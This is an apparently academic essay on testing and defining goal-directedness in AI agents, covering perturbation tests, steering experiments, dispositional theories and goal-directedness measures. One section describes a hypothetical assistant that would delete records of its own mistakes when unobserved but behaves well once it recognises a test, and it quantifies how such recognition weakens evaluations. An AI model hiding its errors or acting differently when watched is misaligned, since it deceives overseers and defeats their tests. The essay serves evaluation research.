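A perturbation test should check whether the candidate outcome still occurs after the system is pushed. The size of the system's response can be misleading, because it often depends on the surroundings. Marken gives the example of a cyclist stopping on a wet road, who may seem to have become more responsive when only the effect of the brakes on speed has changed. Similarly, a game-playing agent may press "right" many more times after a large push than after a small one simply because it has further to go.

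According to *Ensoul* (2023), the procedure is the same for natural and artificial systems. It can also compare related candidate variables. For example, *Ensoul* reports results suggesting that systems intercepting moving objects control optical velocity, not optical acceleration. But the test identifies only what a system controls during a particular task, and the same system may be able to control many other things.

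### Disturbing a policy network

The boat example suits an agent that has to keep something steady. For an agent that has to get somewhere, such as one in a maze, Lee and McShea's concept of persistence is usually easier to apply. In both cases, the tester can choose among several kinds of disturbance.

| Disturbance | What the tester does | What may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Moved agent | Puts the agent somewhere else during an episode | Walls or slopes may bring any agent back |
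| Moved obstacle | Blocks the agent's usual route | The agent may find another route by accident |
| Moved target | Puts the candidate target somewhere else | The agent may have no way to see the change |
| Forced actions | Replaces the agent's chosen actions for several steps | Some mistakes may be impossible to undo |
| Altered activations | Changes activity inside the network while it runs | The change may damage whatever the network uses to pursue the outcome |

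Tests that alter activations need the most care, because silencing an agent's units may break the mechanism that corrects for disturbances, whereas pushing the agent backwards only gives it a disturbance to correct. A more targeted change is to replace some activations with those from an episode in which the goal was elsewhere, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) did with a language model in a grid world.

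The value of R comes from a randomly acting agent placed in the same positions. This baseline is not sufficient, because an agent that always presses "right" will reach the right-hand end of a level far more often than chance, even after someone pushes it back. To detect this, the tester can record an agent's actions in an undisturbed episode and replay them after a disturbance. If the replay recovers as well as the live agent does, the agent's observations contributed nothing to the recovery. Langosco and colleagues made a similar check for one target, a coin, by comparing their agent with one that couldn't see it.

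The tester can calculate persistence separately for rival goals, but should concentrate on moves where the goals conflict. Take the maze agent that learned with red doors, and suppose the tester repeatedly moves it and records 200 moves in a maze with a blue door and a red object. These numbers are also invented. In 100 of the moves, the door and the red object lie in the same direction, and the agent heads for both 95 times. In the other 100 they lie in opposite directions, and the agent heads for the red object 85 times and the door 15 times. With R at 0.5, persistence over all 200 moves is

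- 0.8 for the red object (180 moves towards it)
- 0.1 for the door (110 moves towards it).

The value for the door comes entirely from moves that also led to the red object, so it isn't evidence of even weak pursuit of the door, though it is more than twice what the bacteria usually achieved. In the 100 conflicting moves, persistence is 0.7 for the red object and −0.7 for the door. The tester should measure distance along the shortest open route, because an agent in a maze sometimes has to move away from its goal to reach it.

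### Experiments with language models

Several recent experiments disturb agents built on language models. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer. It instructs a language model to push a task off course by choosing valid but wrong actions until the screen no longer resembles the starting screen. *MAP* (2026) moves target objects at a random point in an episode and measures how often the agent still succeeds, how many extra steps it takes, and whether it goes to at least one other location after the move. Going to another location is weak evidence of recovery, since an agent that wandered anyway would also do it. Measuring how often agents do this in undisturbed episodes would provide a baseline.

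*When Tools Fail* (2026) scores recovery separately from success. This is useful because an agent may succeed without meeting the fault. An agent recovers if it retries after a temporary fault, finds another way to do the task, or sensibly gives up on a task that has become impossible. Giving up does not return the agent to its course, so a test of persistence in Nagel's sense would have to count it separately.

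The most detailed results come from McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while adding a fixed pattern to their activations at every token to push their answers towards an unrelated topic. In one case they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability and steered it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. Another model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the next 75.

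Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8 per cent of all the steered answers its last attempt scored higher than its first. Four smaller models did this less than 1 per cent of the time. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering caused them. But only about half of the larger model's restarts led to a higher score, which is roughly what we would expect if each new attempt were another draw from the same range of answers. The restart figures alone are therefore weak evidence that the model can get back on course.

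When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an answer that began off topic, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of those corrections worked. The model therefore seems to detect that an answer is off topic largely from the text so far. McKenzie and colleagues contrast this with monitoring its own internal state, but it is still feedback on the cybernetic account, because that text is normally the model's own output.

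They also compared what the steered model wrote after a natural correction with what it wrote after an equally long on-topic passage. The natural corrections led to 2.1 times as much improvement, so the on-topic words already in the text explain only about half of the recovery. Silencing 26 internal features associated with self-correction reduced the share of answers with successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while silencing random features did not reduce restarts. This is reasonable evidence that a language model can sometimes return to a question under continuing disturbance, though it rarely does so openly.

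### Recovery without a goal

Trying again after a setback can also be a habit. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a task in which a model builds a tower of 15 blocks that falls at a set height, after which the model can rebuild or give up. Another task counts how many measurements a model takes when each one adds less information than the last. The paper warns that a model may keep measuring because it is stuck in a loop, so the number of repetitions doesn't show whether the behaviour is habitual or deliberate.

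Recovery can occur within a single forward pass. Each layer of a language model adds to a running total, which the network finally converts into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took a model with 7 billion weights and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the score of the model's preferred token, and other late layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

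Dropout, a training technique that randomly silences units and so favors networks with backups, cannot explain the backups in this model, because its developers trained it without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may occasionally break parts of a network by itself, which would make backups useful during training. If so, the backups could have a function on the etiological account even though nothing in the finished network pursues their effect.

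Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after ablating individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in models of several families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it was so large that the model did better after the ablation. They attribute perhaps 30 per cent of it to normalization, a step that divides the running total by a measure of its overall size. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a token's score of 10. Removing it makes the total smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains grows by, say, 2 per cent. The new score is

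(10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69.

The score has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no part of the network has responded to the loss, so the smaller drop is as passive as the ball's return to the bottom of the bowl.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation for much of the rest. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the signal. They then weakened or reversed this signal by different amounts. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to it, and 52 of those opposed it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well. The opposing components, which the paper calls counterweights, were already active before any ablation, so removing the signal also removes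 their opposition, which looks like repair.

Suppose an early component adds 10 to a score and a counterweight subtracts 7 in response, leaving 3. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3 instead of 10, and 70 per cent of the loss seems to have been repaired.

A counterweight can even pass the variance test. If the early component's contribution has a variance of 16 and the counterweight always subtracts 0.7 times that contribution, the counterweight's variance is 7.84. The total variance is then 1.44, whereas independent contributions would give about 24. The fixed proportion doesn't rule out control, since the air conditioner with a constant k also responds in fixed proportion to its error.

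The difference appears when the tester disturbs the corrective part. If a heater loses half its power, a thermostat leaves it on for longer, because the room is still cold. In the example above, halving the counterweight's output means it subtracts 3.5 instead of 7, so the score rises to 6.5. The counterweight makes no further correction because it reads the early component, not the resulting score. A later component might compensate, but that would need a separate test.

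### A goal without recovery

The person looking for the heat source had the same goal throughout each search, but persistence was low whenever the plate felt equally cool everywhere. Lee and McShea make a similar point about a blindfolded person looking for a pizza in a large field. If he can't smell it from more than 10 metres away, his persistence beyond that distance is zero. They recommend calculating persistence separately for each range of distances, since an average over the whole field would hide his steady approach once he is close.

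A trained agent can also fail because it lacks the skill to reach its goal. Suppose an agent heads for a coin but jumps badly and keeps falling into a pit in front of it. To avoid mistaking the pit for the agent's goal, the tester can fill in the pit, move the coin, and push the agent off course on flat ground. If the agent returns to the coin wherever it is, it failed earlier because it jumped badly. If it heads for where the pit used to be, the coin was probably not its goal.

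Recovery also depends on the strength of the disturbance. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, successful restarts were most common at a moderate level of steering. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the model repeat itself or write nonsense. A tester who tried only strong steering would have found almost no recovery. Their count also leaves out cases where a model drifted back to the question without an explicit restart, so the low figures for the smaller models don't show that those models never recovered.

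Instructions can also change the result. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of answers with a restart rose from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent, and with a successful restart from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. So ability was not the only thing limiting the model's recovery without the instruction. By contrast, training a smaller model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more successful.

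When an agent fails a perturbation test, the tester should repeat it with an easier task, a more visible target and a milder disturbance. If persistence rises well above the baseline, the agent was probably pursuing the outcome but lacked the skill or information to reach it. If persistence stays at chance even in the easiest version, the agent may have no such goal, or it may lack the ability to show one.

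## Goals as what a system would do

A glass can be fragile for years without breaking. Fragility is a disposition, a property that concerns what a thing would do in certain circumstances, whether or not they arise. If goals are dispositions too, an agent that shows no goal in any test may still have one. Philosophers have also proposed dispositional theories of functions, which are easy to mistake for theories of goals.

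### Functions without a history

Most bees never use their stings, yet a sting has an obvious function. Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, hold that a trait has a function if its effects give the creature a propensity to survive in its natural habitat. They model this on fitness. If fitness is a propensity, a fit animal can still die in a rockfall, and if it survives, its fitness can help explain why. This would answer the old complaint that "the survival of the fittest" is an empty phrase because the fittest are simply the ones that survive.

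Bigelow and Pargetter want functions to explain survival in the same way. On the etiological account, they argue, a trait has its function only because it has already helped its bearers survive, so explaining the trait's survival by its function would be circular. Mitchell replies in *Function, Fitness and Disposition* that the propensity theory doesn't address the problem etiological theories were meant to solve. That problem is to explain why a trait is there at all, which a propensity to survive from now on cannot do.

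The two theories disagree about new traits and obsolete ones. On the propensity theory, a useful mutation has a function as soon as it appears, and a trait loses its function once it no longer helps in the natural habitat. Bigelow and Pargetter imagine a world exactly like ours that came into being by chance five minutes ago. They think hearts would have functions there. By the same reasoning, so would the parts of an exact copy of a trained network that arose by chance.

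To cover tools as well as organs, they suggest replacing survival with a propensity for selection. For part of a network, the question becomes whether it would survive further training because of what it does. Suppose training uses weight decay of strength λ, so that each step is

w ← w − η(∂L/∂w + λw).

If a weight does not affect the loss, its gradient is zero, and weight decay multiplies it by 1 − ηλ at each step. When ηλ is 0.0001, the weight halves in about 6,900 steps. If the weight is useful, shrinking it raises the loss, and the gradient counteracts the decay. The weight settles where the two balance, at ∂L/∂w = −λw. To find out which of a weight's effects preserves it in AlexNet, a tester could continue training without pictures of pandas. If the weight faded without them but not with them, its function was to help recognise pandas.

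The result depends on which further training the tester has in mind. Bigelow and Pargetter admit a similar vagueness about habitats. After a sudden change, we keep treating the old environment as the natural one for a while, then at some point switch to the new one. For a language model that learned first from existing texts and then from human ratings, it is unclear which kind of training should count.

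Bigelow and Pargetter's theory also has trouble with the sound of the heartbeat, which helps people survive because doctors use it in diagnosis. It seems wrong to say that the sound has the function of alerting doctors. They answer that the sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping and would be there whether or not it helped anyone. They concede that the theory may need rewording to exclude such cases.

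Robert Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), does without survival altogether. In his theory, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. An assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine can do one simpler task and the tasks happen in the right order. More exactly, the function of x in a system s is to φ, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to ψ, if

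- x is capable of φ-ing in s, and
- A adequately explains the capacity to ψ partly by appeal to x's capacity to φ.

Cummins argues that pigeons' wings would still be for flying even if flight wasted energy and slightly harmed the species. Ablation is well suited to finding functions of this kind because it measures what a part contributes now.

The definition seems to let in too much, because the heart also contributes to the circulatory system's capacity to make a throbbing noise. Cummins replies that analysing this capacity explains very little, because the parts make noises just as the whole does. A good analysis explains a sophisticated capacity by much simpler ones of a different type. He accepts that this is a matter of degree. He also gives up the idea of malfunction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, a heart with a hole that cannot circulate enough blood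 lacks that function.

Neither theory shows that a network has a goal, since AlexNet's parts can have both kinds of function even though AlexNet pursues nothing. Cummins's analysis could explain how a language model can write a computer virus, but that would not be a reason to think the model is trying to write one. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) similarly distinguishes an AI system's capabilities from its propensities, or systematic tendencies in its behaviour, and reports that measuring both predicts performance better than measuring capabilities alone. A goal is more like a tendency than a capability, but many tendencies, such as preferring a certain writing style, are not goals.

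### If a mouse had appeared

The cybernetic account defines goals by success in reaching them, so it does not easily cover a cat that waits at an empty mousehole. Andrew Woodfield did not hold this account, but in 1976 he considered how its defenders might repair it by asking what the system would have done. Tugby's statement of the simplest version is roughly that the cat's crouching is directed towards catching a mouse if and only if the cat would have caught a mouse had one appeared, adjusting its movements as necessary.

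Tugby argues that this definition fails for the same reasons as the obvious definition of fragility, that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break when struck. A glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile, but it would not break when struck. The padding is a *mask*, something that blocks a disposition from showing without removing it. A real example is a pile of uranium that is disposed to undergo a runaway chain reaction but doesn't, because boron rods absorb the radiation.

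Now suppose the glass has no padding, but a device detects any approaching hammer and instantly toughens the glass. The glass is fragile now, yet it would not break if struck. The device is a *fink* because it removes the disposition when the condition that should trigger it occurs. C. B. Martin introduced finks in 1994 with the example of a live wire attached to a machine that cuts the power as soon as a conductor touches the wire.

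A thing can also seem to have a disposition it lacks. David Lewis imagined a foam dish that isn't fragile but makes an irritating noise when struck, and someone nearby who hears it rips the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but only because of that person. Philosophers call such a case a *mimicker*.

Similar things can happen to the cat. Its owner might bring out some salmon, which it much prefers, just as the mouse came out. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse, although catching one had been its goal until then. Or a sheet of glass in front of the hole might stop the cat from reaching a mouse it was still trying to catch.

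The natural response is to add a condition that excludes interference. In *Teleology*, Tugby considers applying this to another of Israel Scheffler's animals, a dog shut in a cave and pawing at the door. We want to say that the dog would leave if the door opened, but it might feel freezing air on its nose and decide to stay.

- We could add "provided that the dog's goal does not change", but then the definition of a goal mentions goals.
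- We could add "in ideal conditions", but we would need to know the dog's goal already to say which conditions are ideal.
- We could list everything that might interfere, but the list would never end.
- We could add "provided that there are no obstacles", as Woodfield suggested. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, this says only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it, which is true of any outcome.

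Under Lewis's more careful condition for dispositions, a thing must keep the internal property responsible for the disposition long enough to respond. This deals with finks, since the toughened glass has lost the structure that made it fragile. But it doesn't deal with masks, because the padded glass keeps that structure and still doesn't break.

### Tugby's proposal and a reply

Tugby thinks such definitions have failed often enough to justify trying the reverse explanation, though he does not claim to have proved that they all must fail. On the reverse explanation, the dog would leave through an open door because it has the goal of getting out. Goal-directedness is then a real property of a system, which he calls a *power*. It is plastic and persistent, and it is directed towards an outcome whether or not that outcome ever occurs. A system can therefore have a goal and fail to reach it,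 because powers can exist without being exercised. Facts about what the system would do are evidence of the power but do not define it. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) makes a similar point about dispositions, that they may imply conditional statements even if no conditional statement can define them.

Some philosophers find it puzzling that a state could be directed towards something that never happens. Tugby answers that a power is directed towards a type of event, and that types exist as abstract entities even if they never have any instances. He is less sure about impossible goals. In Douglas Ehring's example, Smith tries to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light, and it is odd to say that Smith has a power to do this. Tugby suggests that abstract types may help here too, or that intentional action may need a separate theory.

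In practice, the proposal also gives someone testing a network no new way to discover its goal. Two people who disagree about whether a CoinRun agent has a power directed towards the coin or towards the wall would still have to move the coin and watch. Tugby also asks what, if not its goals, could make it true that a system would behave in a certain way. For a network, the answer is the weights and the program that runs them, which together determine what it would do with any input, apart from any randomness. Tugby allows that lower-level properties can ground a power, so he could accept this answer and still regard the power as real. But the answer weakens the case for positing irreducible goals in networks.

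Those who want to define goals by behaviour can best reply with a proposal by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman. They hold that a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the cases of C. Few of the ways to strike a glass involve padding or a toughening device. Likewise, the owner would produce salmon in very few of the cases where a mouse comes out of the hole.

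With a network, we can spell this out without mentioning goals or obstacles. Take a program that generates mazes, and say that an agent is directed towards red objects if it reaches one within 200 moves in at least 90 per cent of the mazes that have an open path, even when a tester moves it to a random position along the way. This definition is not circular, and it is not trivial, because many agents would fail to meet it. Barbara Vetter has worried that the original proposal is trivial, and it certainly would be if "suitable" meant whatever proportion gives the right answer. Fixing the figure in advance avoids this but makes the boundary arbitrary. That seems acceptable if goal-directedness comes in degrees, as both Nagel and Tugby believe.

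Scheffler's bowl of cream, which the cat would also go for, needs a different set of cases. The cat would presumably leave if someone blocked the mousehole, but it would keep crouching if someone took all the cream out of the house. An agent that is always too clumsy to succeed is a harder case. A tester could count how often it approaches the red object instead of how often it reaches it, but an agent might be too clumsy even to approach. So the reply may not completely define a goal, but it does make precise much of what a tester wants to know about a network, which is what it would do across a stated range of circumstances.

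### When a model recognises a test

Suppose a language model works as an office assistant, and would delete the records of its own mistakes if it could and nothing suggested that anyone was checking. A tester builds a simulated office and leaves the records unprotected, but the company's name is obviously invented and the inbox contains only three emails. The model recognises the test, as language models sometimes do, and leaves the records alone. The clues have masked the model's disposition without removing it, and the model would have deleted the records in a more convincing office.

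Now suppose that the office is otherwise convincing, but unprotected records are so rare that finding them is a clue that this is a test. Until the model finds them, it is in a state in which it would delete any records it came across in a more ordinary way. Finding these records changes that state, so it doesn't delete them. If we attribute the disposition to the network in its current state, including its activations and the text it has read so far, this is a fink, because the opportunity to delete the records removes the disposition to do so. If we attribute the disposition to the weights, which have not changed, this is still a mask. A fink for the weights would require something like training that continued during the test and altered them as soon as the records appeared.

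The difference affects how the tester should improve the test. A longer inbox and a better company name may remove the other clues, but if the opportunity itself reveals the test, the tester needs a less conspicuous one, such as records in a folder that the model already edits for other reasons.

A failed test can also mislead. The model might delete the records because it treats the office as fiction and plays a dishonest assistant, though it would never delete them in a real one. As with Lewis's foam dish, something about the test produces the behaviour.

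Even without masks or finks, passing tests gives only limited assurance. Suppose a model would misbehave in a fraction p of conversations, and the tester samples n of them at random. The chance that the model passes every test is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model passes all of 3,000 tests, we can be fairly confident that its rate of misbehaviour is below about 1 in 1,000, since a model with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5 per cent of the time. But a model with a rate just below that would still misbehave nearly 10,000 times in ten million conversations.

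Now suppose that the model recognises a fraction r of the tests and always behaves well when it does, and let p be its rate of misbehaviour the rest of the time. The chance of passing every test is then

(1 − (1 − r)p)ⁿ.

If the model recognises 99 per cent of the tests, the same 3,000 passes rule out only values of p above about 0.1. If it recognises every test, the passes rule out no value of p, and more tests of the same kind will not help.

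Passing a set of tests proves that a disposition is absent only if the tests cover every possible circumstance. For any smaller set, a network could pass every test and still misbehave when it meets a phrase that none of them contained. Testing every input is possible in principle if input length is limited, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of just 100 tokens. Testers can reasonably conclude that a disposition is absent or rare under stated conditions, as long as the model does not respond to some difference between those conditions and the test.

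### Goals that nothing triggers

If goals depend on what a system would do, the chance duplicate has the same goals as the trained network, because it would do the same things in the same circumstances. A goal can also exist without ever having an effect. Tugby distinguishes latent goal-directedness from the active kind. A homing missile in storage is already directed towards destroying a target, though it isn't seeking anything, and a thermostat can be goal-directed even if nobody ever switches it on. The maze agent that trained with red doors may be directed towards red objects even if it only ever runs in mazes where the door is the only red object.

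Counting latent goals as goals risks attributing far too many to a system. A language model might pursue almost any outcome if a user told it to, but it would be absurd to say it already has all those goals. Tugby discusses a similar problem about a benevolent doctor who is physically able to commit murder. He says she has the power to heal but only an *iterated* power to murder, meaning a power to acquire the power to murder, because her character would first have to change radically. Similarly, a network that would pursue an outcome only after further training changed its weights has at most the potential to acquire that goal.

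Instructions are harder to classify because they change what a model does without changing its weights. It may help to ask how much the trigger specifies about the outcome. If a user names the outcome, the goal comes from the instruction, and another user could have named the opposite outcome. A blue door or an unprotected set of records does not specify what to pursue, so if an agent reliably pursues one particular outcome when it encounters either, that goal must come from the agent itself or from something else in its instructions or memory.

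## Changing what an outcome is worth and what an action does

If an agent acts for the sake of an outcome, it should stop when the outcome is no longer worth having or when the action no longer brings it about. Psychologists test animals for both. A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food, or it may press out of habit because food has often followed pressing. Okasha describes two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for telling these apart. The action must depend on whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal (the *goal criterion*) and on the causal link between the action and the outcome (the *instrumental criterion*).

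Both criteria test whether behaviour stems from something like beliefs and desires, so they are stricter than the cybernetic account. An insect that keeps flying towards a light may count as goal-directed for Nagel, but in this debate it is a standard example of mere instinct.

### Rats and levers

Outcome revaluation tests the goal criterion by changing how good the outcome is. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, with no lever present, they fed some of the rats the pellets and made them ill. When these rats had the lever again, they pressed it less than rats that had not learned to avoid the pellets.

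During the final test, pressing the lever produced nothing. If it had still produced pellets, a rat could have learned by pressing that the lever now led to something nasty, and even a pure habit would have weakened. Without pellets, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad.

Long training does not always turn such an action into a habit. The 2021 review *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes rats that could earn pellets only while a tone was on. They pressed about 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and at most 10 times a minute without it. Making the pellets unattractive reduced their pressing whether they had trained for 4, 22 or 66 sessions. But in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, where the appearance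 of the lever signalled each trial, 13 rats were sensitive to the outcome's loss of value after one session but soon became insensitive to it. The test therefore classifies an action only at the time of testing, because the same animal can pass early in training and fail later.

A contingency test changes which action brings about the outcome, either by making the food depend on a different action or by delivering it whether or not the rat presses a lever. In *Updating of action–outcome associations*, normal rats pressed significantly less by the third session after food stopped depending on the lever. Rats with part of the brainstem temporarily shut down did not adjust.

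A rat might also press less because it feels ill, full or tired. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports a design that rules this out by using two levers that earn different foods, since a general drop in activity should reduce pressing on both. After the rats had eaten their fill of one food, they pressed its lever less than the other, even though neither lever produced food any longer.

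Okasha, like several earlier critics, considers the instrumental criterion too demanding. To reason that doing one thing would get it another, an animal must be able to learn new causal links, but it might act from a belief and a desire without that ability. Okasha prefers a vaguer criterion, that the behaviour be so flexible and complex that no explanation without beliefs and desires is feasible. His own example of the *Portia* spider shows the risk of relying on that criterion. The spider makes long detours to reach its prey, apparently after studying the terrain, but experiments show that it follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. A contingency test at least specifies in advance what would count as passing. For networks, it seems best to keep the test and treat failure as evidence about causal learning, since an agent may have a goal without being capable of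 such learning.

### The same tests on a frozen network

Suppose an agent plays a game in which the left door leads to a coin worth 10 points and the right door leads to a gem worth 6. Once the agent reliably goes left, a tester freezes its weights and takes the following steps.

1. Put the agent in a separate room that contains coins but no doors, where picking up a coin now earns nothing. Let the agent keep any memory of this.
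2. Return it to the doors, with the coin and the gem removed, and record its first choice.
3. Repeat the test with a change to some object that is behind neither door. The agent should still go left.
4. Restore the original values, swap the rooms behind the doors, and let the agent see the result of going through each door once. Record its next choice.

A policy that stores only action values should fail the revaluation test. With a discount factor of 0.9, DQN's method would give the left door a value of 9 and the right door 5.4. Neither value includes the information that the left door leads to a coin, so the 9 would stay the same when coins became worthless. The network would keep going left until further training brought that value below 5.4. An agent that stored the layout and the objects' values separately could recalculate at once, getting 0 for the left door and 5.4 for the right.

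But a network can pass the test without planning if it receives the new value as an input. Suppose the screen always displays the coin's current value v, and v varied during training. The network could then have learned which door to choose for each value: the left door is worth 0.9v, so it goes right whenever v is below 6. To make this less likely, the tester can use combinations of values and layouts that never occurred in training.

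An agent can also pass one test and fail the other. For example, it might store which objects usually lie behind each door and choose between doors using the objects' current values. It would then respond correctly when the coin became worthless, but keep choosing the wrong door after the rooms were swapped.

A frozen network with no memory cannot pass the contingency test unless the swap is visible on the screen. Failing is not evidence that it lacks a goal, since a person who didn't know about the swap would also go left. Agents built on language models can do better, because the text in their context serves as memory. A tester could swap the effects of two of the agent's tools and check whether it switches tools after seeing what each one does. Announcing the swap would make the test weaker, because the model might treat the announcement as an instruction to switch.

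### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) generalise the idea behind the contingency test, proposing that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A company that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

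Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3.

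The simplest diagram of this situation has two variables joined by an arrow, D → U, where D is the direction the mouse chooses and U is whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a second layer, which represents how each variable gets its value. For U, this is the pair of chances just calculated. For D, it is the mouse's decision rule, "go right". A researcher can then intervene on the second layer:

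1. Change q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left and the two chances swap.
2. Give the mouse enough trials to notice. If its rule changes to "go left", draw an arrow from the mechanism behind U to the mouse's rule.
3. Make the chance of getting the cheese the same whichever way the mouse goes, and vary that chance. If the rule no longer responds, the mouse had been responding because of what its choice did to U.

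If the mouse behaves as described in both steps, D is a decision and U is what the decision is for. The full diagram places the mouse's position between its choice and the cheese. The mouse should also switch direction if p falls to 0.25, since it will then usually slip. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, changes in p should no longer affect its choice. This would show that the mouse cares about its position only as a means to getting the cheese.

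The mouse has to become aware of each change, which a frozen policy usually cannot do. Suppose engineers train a network in the mouse's place and freeze it once it always goes right. If they move the cheese, the network still goes right, so by this definition it is generally not an agent. If they retrain it, the new policy goes left, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent. They treat a thermostat the same way. If its heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would not adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

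The CoinRun experiments fit this description, since training adapted to moved coins and the frozen agents did not. But those agents could still get around obstacles on the way to the end of the level, and a frozen policy that can do this could do harm even if only its training process counts as an agent. The definition is also less clear for networks that learn within an episode. For example, a language model that switches tools after seeing their new effects has adapted its behaviour without changing its weights.

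The method's results depend on which variables the researcher includes. If the diagram contained the mouse's position but not the cheese, the method would label the position as the mouse's goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers the correct diagram, but only for agents that respond optimally to every intervention.

### Goal-directedness as a score

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, proposes a measure that comes in degrees. It objects that the earlier method gives only a yes or no, and that the answer can change when someone merely relabels the variables. The new measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is based on Dennett's intentional stance. A policy is directed towards an objective to the extent that assuming it pursues the objective helps us predict its actions.

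To make predictions from an objective, we need to know how competently the agent pursues it. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume as little else as possible. For a single decision, these policies have the form

π_β(a | s) = exp(β u(s, a)) / Σ exp(β u(s, a′)),

where u(s, a) is the expected utility of action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. If β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the policy chooses the best action more and more often. The score of the agent's actual policy is then

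MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n))].

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, n is the number of actions available at each, and E is the average over the agent's actual behaviour. The baseline, log(1/n), is the log probability of any action under the prediction that all n are equally likely. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the result, because halving β then gives the same predictions.

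Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best β is the one that predicts exactly this, and the score is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since consistent failure is no accident either, but they mention that such a score could be given a minus sign. The sign matters when two goals conflict. In the invented maze from the discussion of persistence, the agent approached a red object in 85 of the 100 moves where a door lay in the opposite direction. If we treat each move as a separate choice between two directions, the score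 for the red object is about 0.27 nats per move. The score for the door is the same, because the agent avoids the door as often as it approaches the red object.

When the tester doesn't know the goal, the procedure searches a family of utility functions and reports the highest score it finds. The tester still has to decide what those functions can depend on. If they can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some function rewards exactly what the policy does. A bottle cap counts as a perfect optimizer for the same reason. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how strongly a language model is directed towards the text it writes, since that text is its actions.

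They also prove that the measure cannot always distinguish ends from means. If an agent can affect the state of the world next week only through its state tomorrow, the agent scores at least as high for goal-directedness towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. Kenton and colleagues' interventions can distinguish the two, as with the mouse's position.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top edge. The agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other, while wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. In one experiment, they replaced a share of a good policy's moves with random ones. As this share rose from 10 to 50 per cent, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2, and the score with an unknown utility fell from 26.1 to 2.9. An agent can therefore score low because it is incompetent as well as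 because it lacks direction. Some measures for language models are meant to correct for incompetence.

Another experiment enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The best policy's score for the true reward dropped from 37.8 with one goal square to 18.9 with four, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. With an unknown utility, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the full set predicted its path better. With one goal square, the search for an unknown utility found a score of only 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8. The search can miss the best utility function, so its result is a lower bound.

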